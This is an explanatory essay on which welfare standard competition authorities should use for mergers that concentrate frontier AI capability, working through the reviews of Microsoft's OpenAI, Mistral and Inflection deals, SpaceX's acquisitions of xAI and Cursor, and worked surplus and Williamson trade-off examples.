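# Which welfare standard should govern mergers and other deals that concentrate frontier AI capability

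## What merger review decides, and the AI deals it has examined

In merger review, a public authority examines a merger or acquisition and can allow it, attach conditions to it or try to stop it. The usual purpose is to keep companies from buying market power, the ability to charge more or offer less than they could if customers had good alternatives. Every system of merger review uses a welfare standard, the rule for whose gains and losses count when an authority judges a deal. Most authorities use a standard centered on customers and look at prices, quality and choice.

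Frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, fit this arrangement awkwardly. A merger of two of them could raise prices like any other merger. It could also change the risk of a catastrophe, or make it easier or harder for the remaining developers to agree on safety measures. And it would leave fewer companies with security-relevant capability, meaning AI abilities that matter for attack or defence, such as finding software flaws or breaking cryptography. Many of the people affected buy nothing from either company, and the choice of welfare standard determines whether an authority may consider the effects on them.

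### The authorities and their legal tests

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department review mergers. Companies must notify both agencies before closing a deal above a certain value, then wait, usually for 30 days, while one of the two decides whether to investigate further. The threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million, and companies of any size must give notice of deals above $535.5 million, according to Patel in *The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line*, a law firm's commentary on one of the deals described below. To stop a merger, an agency generally has to persuade a court.

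The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can each prohibit a merger by their own decision, which the companies may then challenge in court. The Commission handles mergers between companies with large enough sales across the European Union. Both authorities work in two phases, starting with a short review and then investigating in depth the few deals that still raise doubts.

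Section 7 of the US Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Under the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA asks whether a merger has resulted, or may be expected to result, in a "substantial lessening of competition" in the UK. The European Commission asks whether a merger would cause a "significant impediment to effective competition", in particular by creating or strengthening a dominant position. In ordinary cases, the three tests lead to much the same inquiry. Officials work out which firms compete with each other and whether customers would still have alternatives. They compare the market after the deal with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it.

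None of these phrases mentions consumers, safety or national security. The welfare standard comes from court rulings, agency practice and the authorities' published guidelines. The argument over standards is therefore partly about how to interpret existing statutes and partly about whether legislators should write new wording.

### Surplus, concentration and the four standards

Economists measure what people gain from a purchase as surplus. Consumer surplus is the most a customer would pay minus the price. Someone who would pay $50 a month for an AI coding assistant and pays $20 has a surplus of $30 a month. Producer surplus is the price minus the cost of supply, so if serving that customer costs $12 a month, the seller's surplus is $8 a month.

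Suppose a merger lets the seller raise the price to $25. The customer loses $5, the seller gains $5, and the two surpluses still add up to $38. A second customer, who valued the assistant at $22, now cancels. That sale had been worth $2 to the customer and $8 to the seller, so $10 of surplus is lost. The standards described below treat the $5 transfer and the $10 loss differently.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. If an attacker uses a commercial AI model to find a weakness in a hospital's computers, the patients bear a cost that is not included in the developer's accounts or the attacker's subscription fee.

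Authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. Four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the index rises to 3,400. The increase always equals twice the product of the merging companies' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab. Under their 2023 guidelines, the US agencies presume a merger is unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to above 1,800.

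Calculating the HHI requires defining a market and a unit of sale, and both are open to argument for AI developers. Shares of chatbot users, of paid access for programmers and of computing capacity would give different results. A developer with a very capable unreleased model would have no share in an index of sales, although it might matter a great deal to anyone worried about who holds security-relevant capability.

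A remedy is a sale of assets or a promise about conduct that an authority requires before it approves a deal. For example, it might allow a cloud company to buy an AI developer on condition that rival clouds can keep offering the developer's models.

With these terms the four main standards take a sentence each:

- Under the consumer welfare standard, an authority judges a deal by its effect on customers, through price, quality, choice and innovation.
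- Under the total welfare standard, it adds up customers' and producers' gains and losses, whoever receives them.
- Under the public interest standard, it applies a list of public goals, of which competition is one or to which competition can yield.
- Under the national security standard, it asks whether the deal creates or reduces a risk to the security of the state.

In the coding example, a strict consumer welfare standard counts the first customer's $5 as harm. A total welfare standard ignores the $5, because it goes to the seller, but counts the $10 from the cancelled subscription. As usually applied, neither standard counts effects on the hospital's patients.

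### Partnerships between AI developers and technology companies

Since late 2023, competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight transactions that tie AI developers to large technology companies, according to *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026). The authorities found that nearly all of them fell outside merger law. The article names six of the eight. Four involve companies that train large models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; the French developer Mistral; and Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. The other two involve Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Run:ai, whose software manages AI chips.

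| Deal | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | UK | Not a merger: strong influence, but no step up to control |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Germany | Outside merger control |
| Microsoft and Mistral | UK | Not a merger: no material influence |
| Microsoft and Mistral | Brazil | Outside merger control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | UK | Not reviewable: UK sales and market share too small |
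| Microsoft and Inflection | UK | A merger, cleared on its merits |
| Microsoft and Inflection | EU | Referral by member states closed without a ruling on competition |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Brazil | Review ordered under a discretionary power |
| Google and Character.AI | Brazil | Outside merger control |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | Brazil | Outside merger control |

The Microsoft-OpenAI case shows that the question of control can take up a whole investigation. Before the CMA can assess whether a deal will harm competition, it must establish that a "relevant merger situation" exists. Two enterprises must have ceased to be distinct, and either the target must have enough UK turnover or the two companies together must have more than a 25 percent share of supply of some product or service. For a completed deal, there is also a four-month time limit, which runs from the merger or the disclosure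 of the material facts, whichever is later.

The difficult part is deciding what it means to "cease to be distinct", which the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains. UK law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to sway a company's commercial policy, for example through a right of veto. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice. The highest is a controlling interest in law. A move from one level to a higher one counts as a new merger, which the CMA can review. The CMA conceded that there is no "bright line" between the first two levels, and it has to look at the commercial reality as well as the contracts.

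Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and more than $13 billion in all. For years it was the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's computing capacity, and it held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, except for certain parts, including anything relating to artificial general intelligence. But it had no right to appoint a director. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements had given it one seat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, but it never took up the seat.

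Timing then limited what the CMA could review. In 2019 its staff saw no reason to investigate, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time OpenAI had become a leading developer, the period for reviewing Microsoft's acquisition of material influence had expired. When the two companies signed a new agreement in January 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note, and the CMA again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft's level of influence had not changed. The CMA could have jurisdiction only if that influence rose to de facto control. Germany's Federal Cartel Office met a similar obstacle when it looked at the partnership in 2023, because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft gained its influence.

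Events in November 2023 suggested that such a step might have happened. On 17 November the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning Microsoft. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new research laboratory. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him, and Microsoft publicly confirmed that it would hire any of them. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would leave. The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December, reasoning that a company able to bring about that result might control OpenAI.

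The CMA had prepared a full list of competition concerns, all about rivals and customers, but never had to decide any of them. Microsoft, already strong in cloud services and office software, might restrict its rivals' access to OpenAI's models in those markets. Its tie to OpenAI could also deprive other suppliers of specialised AI computing of an important potential customer. The two companies also overlapped in developing models and selling chatbots.

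The evidence on control changed while the CMA was collecting it. OpenAI at first told the authority that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence. In a later submission, OpenAI described Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage; the CMA removed the details from the published text at the parties' request. Microsoft accepted that it had material influence but denied having more. In January 2025, the two companies renegotiated, and Microsoft gave up exclusivity over most new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal. OpenAI became free to build capacity with others, including through Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend $100 billion initially.

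On 5 March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it, so there was no merger to review. The case timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) dates the formal launch of the inquiry to 4 March. The CMA had by then spent nearly fifteen months on preliminary work to establish whether there was a merger to investigate. It also warned that its finding on jurisdiction was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

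In October 2025 the companies restructured again. Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27 percent in the new OpenAI Group and gave up its right of first refusal on computing. Vaithyanathan takes this as proof that OpenAI's dependence had only changed its form. The equity supports that reading, but it is still a minority holding, and the right Microsoft gave up was one of the sources of influence the CMA had weighed. A second investigation could therefore easily have reached the same result as the first.

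The other cases ended for different reasons. In the Mistral case, the CMA found that computing commitments, a distribution agreement and the prospect of further collaboration did not make the developer so dependent on Microsoft that Microsoft could influence its policy. Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not meet the size tests for review, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the threshold and the CMA did not find that the two companies reached a 25 percent share of supply. The CMA therefore did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had gained.

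Of the AI deals examined, Inflection's had the strangest form, and merger law handled it best. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its founders, and licensed its technology. It did not buy the company, which stayed in business under its existing shareholders. The CMA still treated the arrangement as a merger, holding that a team and its know-how can amount to an enterprise. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger in substance, but the deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, so the Commission could act only on referrals from member states. The states that had referred the deal withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that states could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Brazil's authority,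 CADE, later ordered a review under Article 88(7) of the country's competition law, which lets it call in deals below the revenue thresholds. Vaithyanathan reports that CADE did so because it thought the arrangement had the economic substance of an ordinary acquisition.

### Why such deals escape tests of control

Merger law developed around purchases of companies, typically ones in which a buyer acquires most of the shares and then decides what the target does. Each of the arrangements above provides some of what a purchase would but lacks the feature that the law uses to identify a merger. A minority stake brings a share of the profits, and often information and a say in large decisions, while the founders or a non-profit board keep voting control. A computing contract can give a supplier more influence than votes would over a developer that cannot train its next model without that supplier,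 but the contract takes the form of a supply agreement, which is very common. When a company hires a developer's team and licenses its models, it gains the people and the technology without acquiring any shares.

US law has a somewhat different gap, which lies in its filing rules. The Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock, so a deal can be challenged even if the buyer does not gain control. But the filing rules cover an interest in a partnership or a limited liability company only if it gives control, and OpenAI's commercial arm was first a partnership and then a limited liability company. A non-exclusive licence and a set of job offers do not ordinarily require a filing either. The FTC's main response in this period was a study, which informs the agency about a market but does not rule on any deal. In early 2024 the agency ordered five companies to provide information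 about their AI investments and partnerships.

Vaithyanathan wants merger control, or advance obligations like those in the EU's Digital Markets Act, to cover dependency that builds up over several agreements. The reasons given are that infrastructure choices made while a developer is small become hard to reverse before any authority can review them, and that a supplier with a stake in a developer can learn about its technical plans through billing and board access. Authorities' other tool, enforcement against conduct, comes late. Several authorities, for example, have acted against Meta for restricting rival AI assistants on WhatsApp, but only once Meta had the power to restrict them.

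A broader control test would also cover ordinary investment, as Vaithyanathan accepts. That is a real drawback for AI developers, which need more capital and computing than almost any other young companies and can get them from only a few places. The deals examined so far also give less reason to rewrite the control test generally than Vaithyanathan suggests. Control was the obstacle to review with OpenAI in the UK and with Mistral, but with Anthropic, and with Inflection in Brussels, the target's sales were too small. A threshold based on the value of the deal would have brought the latter two under review without changing the meaning of control.

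### The acquisitions of 2026

Two deals in 2026 were outright purchases, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, made both. It first bought xAI, Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models. The companies signed SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) on 31 January, with closing planned for 2 February. The agreement made closing conditional on shareholder approval and the absence of any legal prohibition, among other things, but not on clearance by a competition authority, which is a usual condition in large mergers.

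The likely reason is a little-known exemption in US rules, which require no filing when buyer and target are already "the same person", including when the same individual controls both companies. Patel suggests that the companies may have relied on it for a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Neither company has confirmed this, and whether the exemption applied depends on Musk's exact holdings. In an informal reply to a query about another merger, FTC staff read the exemption as requiring at least 50 percent of the voting securities, and said a contractual right to appoint half the directors was not enough. Musk had 79 percent of the votes in SpaceX, on Patel's figures, and a "controlling stake" of unstated size in xAI. The deal closed two days after signing, which also suggests that the companies used the exemption but doesn't prove it, since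 companies can file before they sign a final agreement.

Tesla, where Musk is also chief executive, had invested in xAI and wanted to convert its holding into SpaceX shares. The conversion required a filing, and in March 2026 Tesla obtained US clearance for what Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes as a small stake. The conversion of a minority investment therefore went through the notification system, even though the purchase of xAI itself may not have.

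Even when a deal is exempt from filing, the agencies can still sue under the Clayton Act after it closes, but they would need a theory of harm. The obvious theory, that the merger removed a competing model developer, does not apply here, because SpaceX's AI business came with xAI, according to the company's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing. Patel suggests another theory, that SpaceX could build data centres in orbit and then deny rival developers access to them, but admits that courts are sceptical of cases built on speculative future markets. SpaceX does not expect to begin deploying these orbital data centres before 2028.

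In the second purchase, SpaceX bought Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor. The companies began a computing partnership in April 2026, signed a merger agreement on 16 June and closed the deal on 14 August at an implied value of $60 billion in SpaceX shares, according to Nordqvist (2026), *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. Nordqvist does not mention a competition review, and if there was one, it did not stop the deal. The companies presumably had to file, because the price was hundreds of times the US filing threshold and Musk did not control Anysphere. The two months between the agreement and closing left time for the standard waiting period.

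A reviewer would have had issues to examine in SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. Cursor had been training its own models and had said that a shortage of computing capacity was holding it back. It also sold programmers access to models from SpaceX's competitors, and at closing the companies had not disclosed whether that access would continue on the same terms. Merger authorities are familiar with buyers that own both a supplier and a shop that sells its rivals' products, and they can easily assess the problem under the consumer welfare standard. SpaceX also told investors that data from developers' daily work in Cursor could improve SpaceX's own models. The consumer welfare standard does not cover whether that gain in capability would be good or bad for anyone other than customers.

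None of these deals gave one leading frontier developer control of another. The closest is Google's minority stake in Anthropic, which the CMA examined in 2024 and left outside merger law because it found no material influence. A welfare standard governs only the deals that reach review, and Inflection in the UK is the only case in the table in which an authority is known to have applied its test to the deal's effects. A different standard would not have changed most of the other outcomes. If one leading developer bought another outright, the deal would be a change of control on any definition and, unless the two already had the same owner, far too large to escape notification. The authorities would then have to decide which effects to weigh.

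## The consumer welfare standard

The consumer welfare standard protects businesses as well as individuals, so a hospital that pays for access to a model matters as much as a student with a chatbot subscription. Its supporters want authorities to block a merger of close rivals if no other firm can replace the competition between them, so the standard need not lead to lenient decisions.

### From Bork to the modern version

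Robert Bork, a Yale law professor who later became a federal judge, made the standard famous in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). In the 1960s, US courts had blocked mergers between quite small rivals, partly to preserve small businesses. In 1966, for instance, the Supreme Court ruled against a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had about 7.5 percent of local sales. Drawing on the work of Aaron Director and other economists at the University of Chicago, Bork argued that such rulings harmed shoppers by protecting competitors from competition, which is the paradox in the title. He also argued that Congress had meant antitrust law to serve only consumer welfare.

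Bork, however, used "consumer welfare" to mean something close to total welfare. In the earlier example of the coding assistant, he would have ignored the $5 that moved from a customer to the seller, because he counted the seller's owners as consumers too, and considered only the $10 lost when another customer cancelled. He also accepted that a merger's cost savings could outweigh such a loss, a trade-off he borrowed from the economist Oliver Williamson.

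Courts and agencies adopted Bork's phrase but not his definition. In a 1979 case brought by a buyer of hearing aids who complained of price-fixing, the Supreme Court quoted Bork when it called the Sherman Act, the oldest US antitrust statute, a "consumer welfare prescription". The Department of Justice's *1982 Merger Guidelines* described the result of market power as "a transfer of wealth from buyers to sellers and a misallocation of resources", and so treated both the $5 and the $10 as harm. Under revisions in 1997, cost savings could justify a merger only if they prevented harm to customers in the affected market. This is the modern version of the standard, in which the merging companies' own profits do not count in a deal's favour.

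The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (2010) also widened the idea of harm beyond price, warning in their guidelines that market power can lead to lower quality, less variety, poorer service or less innovation even if prices stay the same. Some economists now want the standard to protect suppliers and workers as well as buyers. Ten prominent economists and lawyers took that position in 2023, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's hostile reply, *Antitrust Enforcement in the Crosshairs*. In a merger of frontier AI developers, this broader standard would cover the researchers whom only a handful of companies compete to hire.

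### The case for a single goal

Supporters argue that authorities can measure the effects the standard covers, because economists can estimate them from records of prices, sales and switching between suppliers. This is true up to a point. In November 2024 the CMA provisionally found that a merger of two business travel companies, American Express Global Business Travel and CWT, would harm customers. By February 2025 it had reversed that view because it had concluded that CWT was a weaker competitor than it had thought. *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a paper from the App Association, a technology trade group, describes the case and also reports that major US merger investigations lasted 12.3 months on average in 2025. Travel management changes slowly, but AI developers can replace their leading models several times in a year, so the evidence in an AI case may describe products that customers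 have stopped using.

A further argument for the standard is that a single goal limits political discretion, because a judge can check whether the agency has proved its case. An official who can choose among five goals can find one to support almost any decision, which gives companies a reason to lobby over the choice. Marar (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law*, warns that adding aims such as labour rights and environmental protection would politicise the law and make it less predictable for business.

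Recent events in the United States show the limits of this protection. Gail Slater, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, left in February 2026. *Candeub confirmation hearing sharpens the enforcement agenda, leaves the independence question open*, a commentary by the consultancy FGS Global, says the administration removed her after a dispute over a settlement it wanted. Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* reports that Stanley Woodward, a senior department official, has argued that it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders simply to defer to unelected staff. A Supreme Court decision has also weakened the FTC's independence from the White House, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

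The standard constrains an agency that goes to court, because the agency must prove harm to competition before a judge. It does much less when an agency settles or lets a deal through, so a government that favoured one AI developer could decline to sue. States can bring their own cases, and some won a jury verdict against the concert company Live Nation after the Justice Department had settled. Supporters of the standard still have the better argument on this point, because a longer list of goals would not make federal officials more independent and would give them more reasons to cite for their decisions.

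Their remaining premise is that other harms have their own laws. Marar accepts that AI raises issues of safety, privacy and national security, and that some of them overlap with competition, but would leave the rest to dedicated statutes. This makes practical sense because a safety statute can bind every developer, whereas a merger authority can impose conditions only on companies that want to merge. The authority's staff are also lawyers and economists, who have no special ability to judge whether a model is dangerous. But the premise fails wherever the other law is missing or weak.

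In *How China Accidentally Made Consumer Welfare Cool Again*, Takigawa and Radic (2026) add an argument based on rivalry with China. They write that innovation and efficiency have become sources of national strength, and that consumer welfare analysis already protects both. They don't want authorities to promote national champions, but they defend the standard partly because it happens to serve a different goal. That reasoning works only for goals that align with customers' interests. Technological leadership may be one, but it is far less clear that protection from catastrophe is.

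### Two frontier developers under the standard

Suppose two leading developers want to merge. Officials would first define the market, usually by asking whether a single company that controlled a group of products could profitably raise their price by about 5 percent. They might start with paid access to models that can complete long programming tasks. If a price rise would drive many customers to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, officials would add those to the market and repeat the test. The answer could vary by customer. A law firm that summarises documents can probably use an older model, while a software company that relies on the most capable models may have only three or four suppliers.

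Suppose five developers have market shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, and A and B are the second and third largest. If they merged, the HHI would rise from 2,250 to 3,250, well past the level at which the US agencies presume a merger unlawful. Locke Lord's *The Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department Release Final 2023 Merger Guidelines* explains that the agencies also apply the presumption when the merged company would have more than 30 percent of the market and the HHI would rise by more than 100 points. A and B would together have 45 percent. They could try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a new rival was about to enter.

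Officials can also make a case without market shares. Under *Guideline 2* of the Department of Justice's 2023 guidelines, evidence of substantial competition between the merging companies can itself indicate harm. In an AI case, this evidence might include customers testing both companies' models before choosing one, or internal messages about cutting a price because the other developer had launched something better.

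Comparing the two developers' list prices can be misleading. Developers generally charge by the token, a piece of text a few letters long, and models differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. If A charges $50 per million tokens and uses 200,000 on a typical job, while B charges $20 per million and uses 500,000, the job costs $10 with either developer, even though B's list price is 60% lower.

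Economists can then estimate the pressure to raise prices, a measure known as upward pricing pressure. Suppose each job costs either developer $4 in computing, leaving $6 of profit, and that 40 of every 100 jobs A would lose after a price rise would go to B. Before the merger, A loses the profit on all 100. Afterwards, the merged company keeps $6 on each of the 40 that go to B, a total of $240, or $2.40 for each job A loses. Its incentive to raise A's price is the same as if A's computing cost had risen from $4 to $6.40 per job. The measure tends to be high for AI developers because the $4 excludes the cost of training, which doesn't depend on how many jobs they sell. The companies would answer that they need the $6 to pay for their next model.

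A merger can harm customers even if prices fall. If competition would cut the price of a job to $5 within a year, but the merged company would charge $7, the merger costs customers $2 per job even though they would pay less than they do now.

Innovation would probably be the largest issue and the hardest to measure. When A releases a better model today, some of its new customers come from B. After the merger, those sales would come out of the merged company's own revenue, so it would gain less from each release and might close one of the two research programmes. The companies would probably reply that they could pool their computing capacity and train a model that neither could train alone. Officials would have to decide which effect was larger, but in either case they would treat faster progress as a benefit to customers. If the companies said that merging would let them slow down and test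 more, officials would treat the delay as a harm to customers unless customers wanted the extra testing.

On these facts, an authority would very likely oppose the merger. The standard is more lenient toward partnerships like Microsoft's with OpenAI. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, finds little reason to intervene in them, because the large platforms supply money and computing, the developers supply research, and most developers deal with several platforms. That reasoning doesn't apply to A and B, which sell the same thing to the same customers.

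### Safety as product quality

Safety can count as a kind of quality in this analysis. Customers want a model that does not leak their data, delete their files or give them dangerous medical advice, and competition can push developers to provide one. A merger that weakens this competition can make the product less safe without changing its price.

Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Each year, there is a 1 percent chance that an agent will make a mistake costing the company $2 million, so its expected loss is $20,000. After a merger, the developer cuts back on testing and the chance doubles. The company still pays $100,000, but its expected loss rises by $20,000 a year, which leaves it as badly off as if the price had risen by a fifth.

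An authority could look for evidence of competition on safety in the safety questions customers ask before buying, the liability terms they negotiate, or the sales a developer lost after an accident. If customers can't tell a safer model from a less safe one, developers gain little by competing on safety, and an authority would struggle to show that a merger had weakened that competition.

The approach also covers only harm to the buyer. Suppose B screens requests for signs of criminal use, at a cost of $1 a month for each of its million customers, and A does not. After the merger, the company drops B's screening and passes on the saving, so B's customers gain $1 million a month. One of them is an extortion gang that uses the model to break into clinics' computers, and the model works very well for the gang. Without the screening, the gang attacks four more clinics a month, and each attack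 costs the clinic and its patients $500,000.

An authority applying the consumer welfare standard would find a lower price and no loss of quality. It would presumably refuse to count the gang's profits as a benefit, but it would still leave out the $2 million a month that the clinics and their patients lose, which is twice what the customers gain. Even if some of the clinics subscribe to the same model, the authority would consider only what they get as subscribers.

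If the merged company instead extended B's screening to A's customers, those customers would pay more, and the company would refuse requests from some honest security researchers. Under the consumer welfare standard this is harm, even though the clinics would be safer.

Liability law can narrow the gap. If a business must pay for damage its AI agents do to strangers, it will want agents that do not harm them, and the strangers' safety becomes part of the quality it is buying. This works for accidents at law-abiding companies, but works badly for criminals, who do not expect to pay, and for disasters that nobody can trace to a customer or that cost more than any customer owns.

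### Objections and replies

Critics can extend the objection from the ordinary crime in the clinic example to catastrophes. If a merger raised the chance that someone would use AI to start a pandemic, an authority applying the standard would have no way to count that risk. A supporter might reply that a pandemic would kill customers too, but one person's subscription hardly changes the risk, so the risk hardly affects what anyone will pay for a model and would not show up in prices or sales.

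The better reply is that a safety statute should deal with catastrophic risk. That answers the objection for dangers that depend on what each developer does, such as releasing a model without enough testing, but not if the number of developers itself affects the risk. A safety regulator can order a company to test its models, but it usually cannot recreate a competitor lost in a merger.

The standard is also hard to apply to free and subsidised products. Many people pay nothing for their chatbot, and the usual price test does not work there because raising a price of zero by 5 percent leaves it at zero. Supporters can test for a small drop in quality instead, or treat personal data and attention to advertising as the payment. Barnett acknowledges that users may be paying with data but regards free digital services as a large gain for consumers, and points out that leading technology companies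 have often lost their position quickly. Subsidies are harder to deal with. When investors cover part of the cost of each subscription, the present price is a poor guide to what customers would pay after a merger, and an authority must guess how long the subsidy would have lasted without one. The standard can handle free and subsidised products in principle, but it then loses some of the measurability its supporters claim for it.

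The New Brandeis school objects to the goal of the consumer welfare standard itself. The school is named after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who distrusted large companies, and its best-known member is Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's article makes the school's case that Congress passed the merger law to protect democracy and small business and to limit inequality, and that economists later replaced those aims with prices and output. It adds that large companies use their political influence to change the rules in their favour, a harm that estimates of price rises don't include. The article also disputes that merger savings are common. It reviews the research and finds no study in which savings were large enough to offset a predicted price rise.

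The ten economists and lawyers whom the article attacks also think there is too much monopoly power, and some accept that there is little or no evidence that merger savings help competition on average. But they want to keep the focus on trading partners, because some mergers do help and case-by-case analysis can identify them. Takigawa and Radic defend size more directly. They argue that large companies often pay for the research and infrastructure in AI and semiconductors, so authorities should ask whether a company has harmed competition, not whether it has grown large.

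The two camps would probably agree about A and B, but they would disagree about a deal that left customers better off and gave one company much more influence. Whether such power is a harm in itself is a separate question. The New Brandeis critique also omits catastrophic risk. The harms it lists concern democracy, inequality and growth, and an authority could address all of them without asking whether a merger makes a disaster more likely.

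### US policy in 2026

Khan's FTC and the Justice Department issued the current US merger guidelines in December 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) calls them "a major departure" from the earlier ones, with more emphasis on market structure. On 18 February 2025 both agencies told their staff to keep using them, although many people had expected the second Trump administration to withdraw them. In his memo *Merger Guidelines* (2025), FTC chairman Ferguson argued that guidelines which change with every administration become useless to businesses and courts, and described the 2023 text as largely a restatement of earlier guidelines and case law. The Justice Department's memo, Assefi's *Use of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025), keeps them "until further notice". Both memos leave room for later revisions.

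The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. The 30 percent threshold, for example, comes from a 1963 Supreme Court ruling, but the agencies had left it out of the 2010 guidelines. Critics outside government have disagreed more sharply. *Merger Guidelines Memoranda* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, treats the decision to keep the guidelines as a blunder. The App Association complains that the guidelines depart from consumer welfare, while the Institute for New Economic Thinking had complained that the draft still described competition in terms of price, output, quality and wages.

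The guidelines do not bind judges, and the agencies have made limited use of the newer ideas in them. By October 2025 the agencies had not challenged a merger on the more aggressive theories, according to Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025). In January 2026 an FTC lawyer said the guidelines were helping the agency assess AI deals in a volatile market, according to Brown's *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (2026). The guidelines were still in force in June 2026, when the App Association wrote that the agencies' leaders had shown little interest in following them closely.

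In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry as part of their work on new guidance for collaborations among competitors, including information sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The new guidance would replace guidelines from 2000 that the agencies had withdrawn, and it could matter to AI developers that want to cooperate on safety without merging.

The agencies have become more willing to settle merger cases. Justus, Dunlop and colleagues (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, count at least 12 merger settlements under the second Trump administration by July 2026. In the last two fiscal years of the Biden administration, the FTC reached four and the Justice Department none. Most such settlements require the companies to sell the part of the business where they compete, which for two frontier developers would be nearly all of one company.

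President Trump's nominee to lead the Antitrust Division, Adam Candeub, told a Senate committee in August 2026 that consumer welfare covers more than price. FGS Global reports that Candeub's earlier writing also treats effects on free speech, shareholder control and managers' accountability as antitrust concerns. On that view, the Division might object to a merger that gave one developer great influence over what chatbots tell people about politics, but it would still not consider the clinics in the example above.

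## The total welfare standard, with catastrophic risk added to the sum

Under the total welfare standard, an authority can approve a merger that raises prices, provided the companies gain more than their customers lose. Oliver Williamson, the economist from whom Bork borrowed the idea, worked out when the gains exceed the losses in *Economies as an Antitrust Defense* (1968). A year earlier, the US Supreme Court had ruled that cost savings could not excuse a merger that reduced competition. Williamson replied that a court cannot avoid the trade-off by refusing to look at savings, because it has then in effect decided that they are always worth less than the lost competition.

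### Williamson's trade-off

Suppose a merger raises a product's price from P₁ to P₂, cuts the cost of each unit from C₁ to C₂, and reduces annual sales from Q₁ to Q₂. Customers who keep buying pay (P₂ − P₁) × Q₂ more, but the company receives the same amount, so the transfer drops out of the total. That leaves the cost saved on the units still sold, minus the surplus lost on the sales that no longer happen:

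change in total welfare ≈ (C₁ − C₂) × Q₂ − ½ × (P₂ − P₁) × (Q₁ − Q₂)

Economists call the term after the minus sign the deadweight loss. The ½ appears because the customers who stop buying valued the product somewhere between the old price and the new one, so on average they each lose half the price rise.

Williamson also wrote the condition in proportions. A merger raises total welfare if

(C₁ − C₂)/C₁ > (k/2) × η × ((P₂ − P₁)/P₁)²

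where η is the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in sales for each 1 percent rise in price, and k is the ratio of price to cost before the merger. The price rise enters as a square, and the square of a small fraction is tiny. With k at 1 and an elasticity of 2, a 4 percent cost saving makes up for a 20 percent price rise.

An example with invented figures shows how much the total welfare standard can differ from the consumer welfare standard. Two AI developers sell completed programming jobs at their cost of $10 each. They merge, and their cost falls to $9.50 per job. With less competition, they raise the price to $11, and sales fall from 10 billion jobs a year to 8 billion.

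| Yearly effect | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who stay pay more | $1 × 8 billion | −$8 billion |
| Customers who leave lose surplus | ½ × $1 × 2 billion | −$1 billion |
| Profit rises from zero | $1.50 × 8 billion | +$12 billion |
| Total welfare | | +$3 billion |

An authority would oppose the merger under the consumer welfare standard, because consumers would lose $9 billion, but approve it under the total welfare standard, because the net gain would be $3 billion. A saving of 12.5 cents a job, instead of the developers' 50 cents, would have been enough to cover the deadweight loss.

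The result depends heavily on the assumption that price equalled cost before the merger. If each job had cost the developers $8 before the merger and $7.50 after, they would also have lost $2 of profit on each of the 2 billion jobs they no longer sold. This additional $4 billion loss would turn the $3 billion gain into a $1 billion loss. AI developers usually charge well above their running costs, so this second case tends to apply to them.

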